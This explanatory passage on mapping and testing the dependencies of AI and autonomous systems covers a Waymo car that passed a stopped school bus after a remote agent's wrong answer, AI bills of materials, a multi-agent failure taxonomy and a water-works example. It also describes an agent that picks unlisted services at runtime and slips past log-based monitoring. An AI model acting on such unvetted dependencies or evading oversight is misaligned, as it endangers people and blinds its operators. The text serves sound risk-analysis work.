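On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. The NTSB found that the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Every dependency in this case was available, including the remote agent.

All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case is evidence against relying on this safeguard. A car that requests advice because it cannot assess the situation has little basis for rejecting the advice it receives.

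A dependency map can show that a car needs a remote agent and that thousands of cars need the same 70 agents, but not whether a car will act on a wrong answer. To find that out, the company has to give the car planted wrong answers in simulation and count how many it follows. At the water works, the map shows that model C and the person on duty both use model A's forecast, but only a test with bad forecasts can show how often either of them detects the error.

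### Keeping the map up to date

Step 1 is easier if the operator already keeps an inventory. Software companies use a bill of materials, a list of the parts in a program, to find out quickly whether they use a part with a newly discovered flaw. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, gained fields for AI models and training data in 2023 and 2024. For model B, a useful entry would give:

- the supplier, the exact version and the underlying model
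- the company that hosts it and the network it uses
- its instructions, tools and permissions
- every component that reads its output, with the limits that each one assumes

The underlying model matters because two suppliers' products may be based on the same one. The last item would have been the relevant one for Cloudflare's feature file. Even a careful inventory goes out of date when a supplier changes its own suppliers, and the operator may have no right to be told about the change.

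Agents make mapping even harder because they can choose their dependencies while running. Suppose model A becomes an agent that looks up the weather. When its usual service does not respond, it searches for another and finds a site that resells the first service's forecasts. This new dependency is not on the map, and the apparent backup fails for the same reason as the original.

The operator can look for such arrows in the agent's logs, but rare ones are easy to miss. If the agent uses a certain service on one night in 100, independently from night to night, there is a 74 per cent chance that a 30-night log will not include it. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted services is safer, but may leave it without a forecast on a night when an unlisted service would have worked.

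#### Where the operator's view ends

Two Australian analyses of multi-agent systems help to show how much such a map can cover. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents within one organisation and warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They identify six ways for such systems to fail:

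| Failure | What a dependency map can reveal |
|---|---|
| Unreliable output spreads from agent to agent | the possible routes |
| Agents misunderstand one another or lose information | the links where this could happen |
| Agents built on similar models fail together | the shared model, if the inventory lists it |
| Agents reinforce one another's errors | who reads whose output |
| Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know | little |
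| Agents pursue goals that conflict | little |

The map is most useful for the third of these. For the others, an analyst needs simulations or records of the agents at work. The paper recommends combining several such methods and exposing a system to real consequences in stages.

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. In the first of its three tiers, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations follow agreed rules, and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Under the framework, organisations should recognise where their control ends, because some failures arise between agents in ways that no single organisation can prevent.

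The tier determines how much of the dependency map an operator can draw. Inside the works, the operator can inspect every cable. If model A also gets warnings of power cuts from the electricity company's agent, a contract could require the company to disclose which model and network its agent uses. If the warnings come from an unknown agent on the open internet, the operator can mark that agent on the map but can learn almost nothing about it.

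The operator can still apply step 5 to that node. Whatever the node depends on, its warnings may stop, be false or arrive in the hundreds. If the controller returns to 1.0 mg/L and follows the measured flow when it has no valid plan, it can cope with the warnings stopping, whatever the cause. False warnings are harder to handle, because a plan based on them may look valid.
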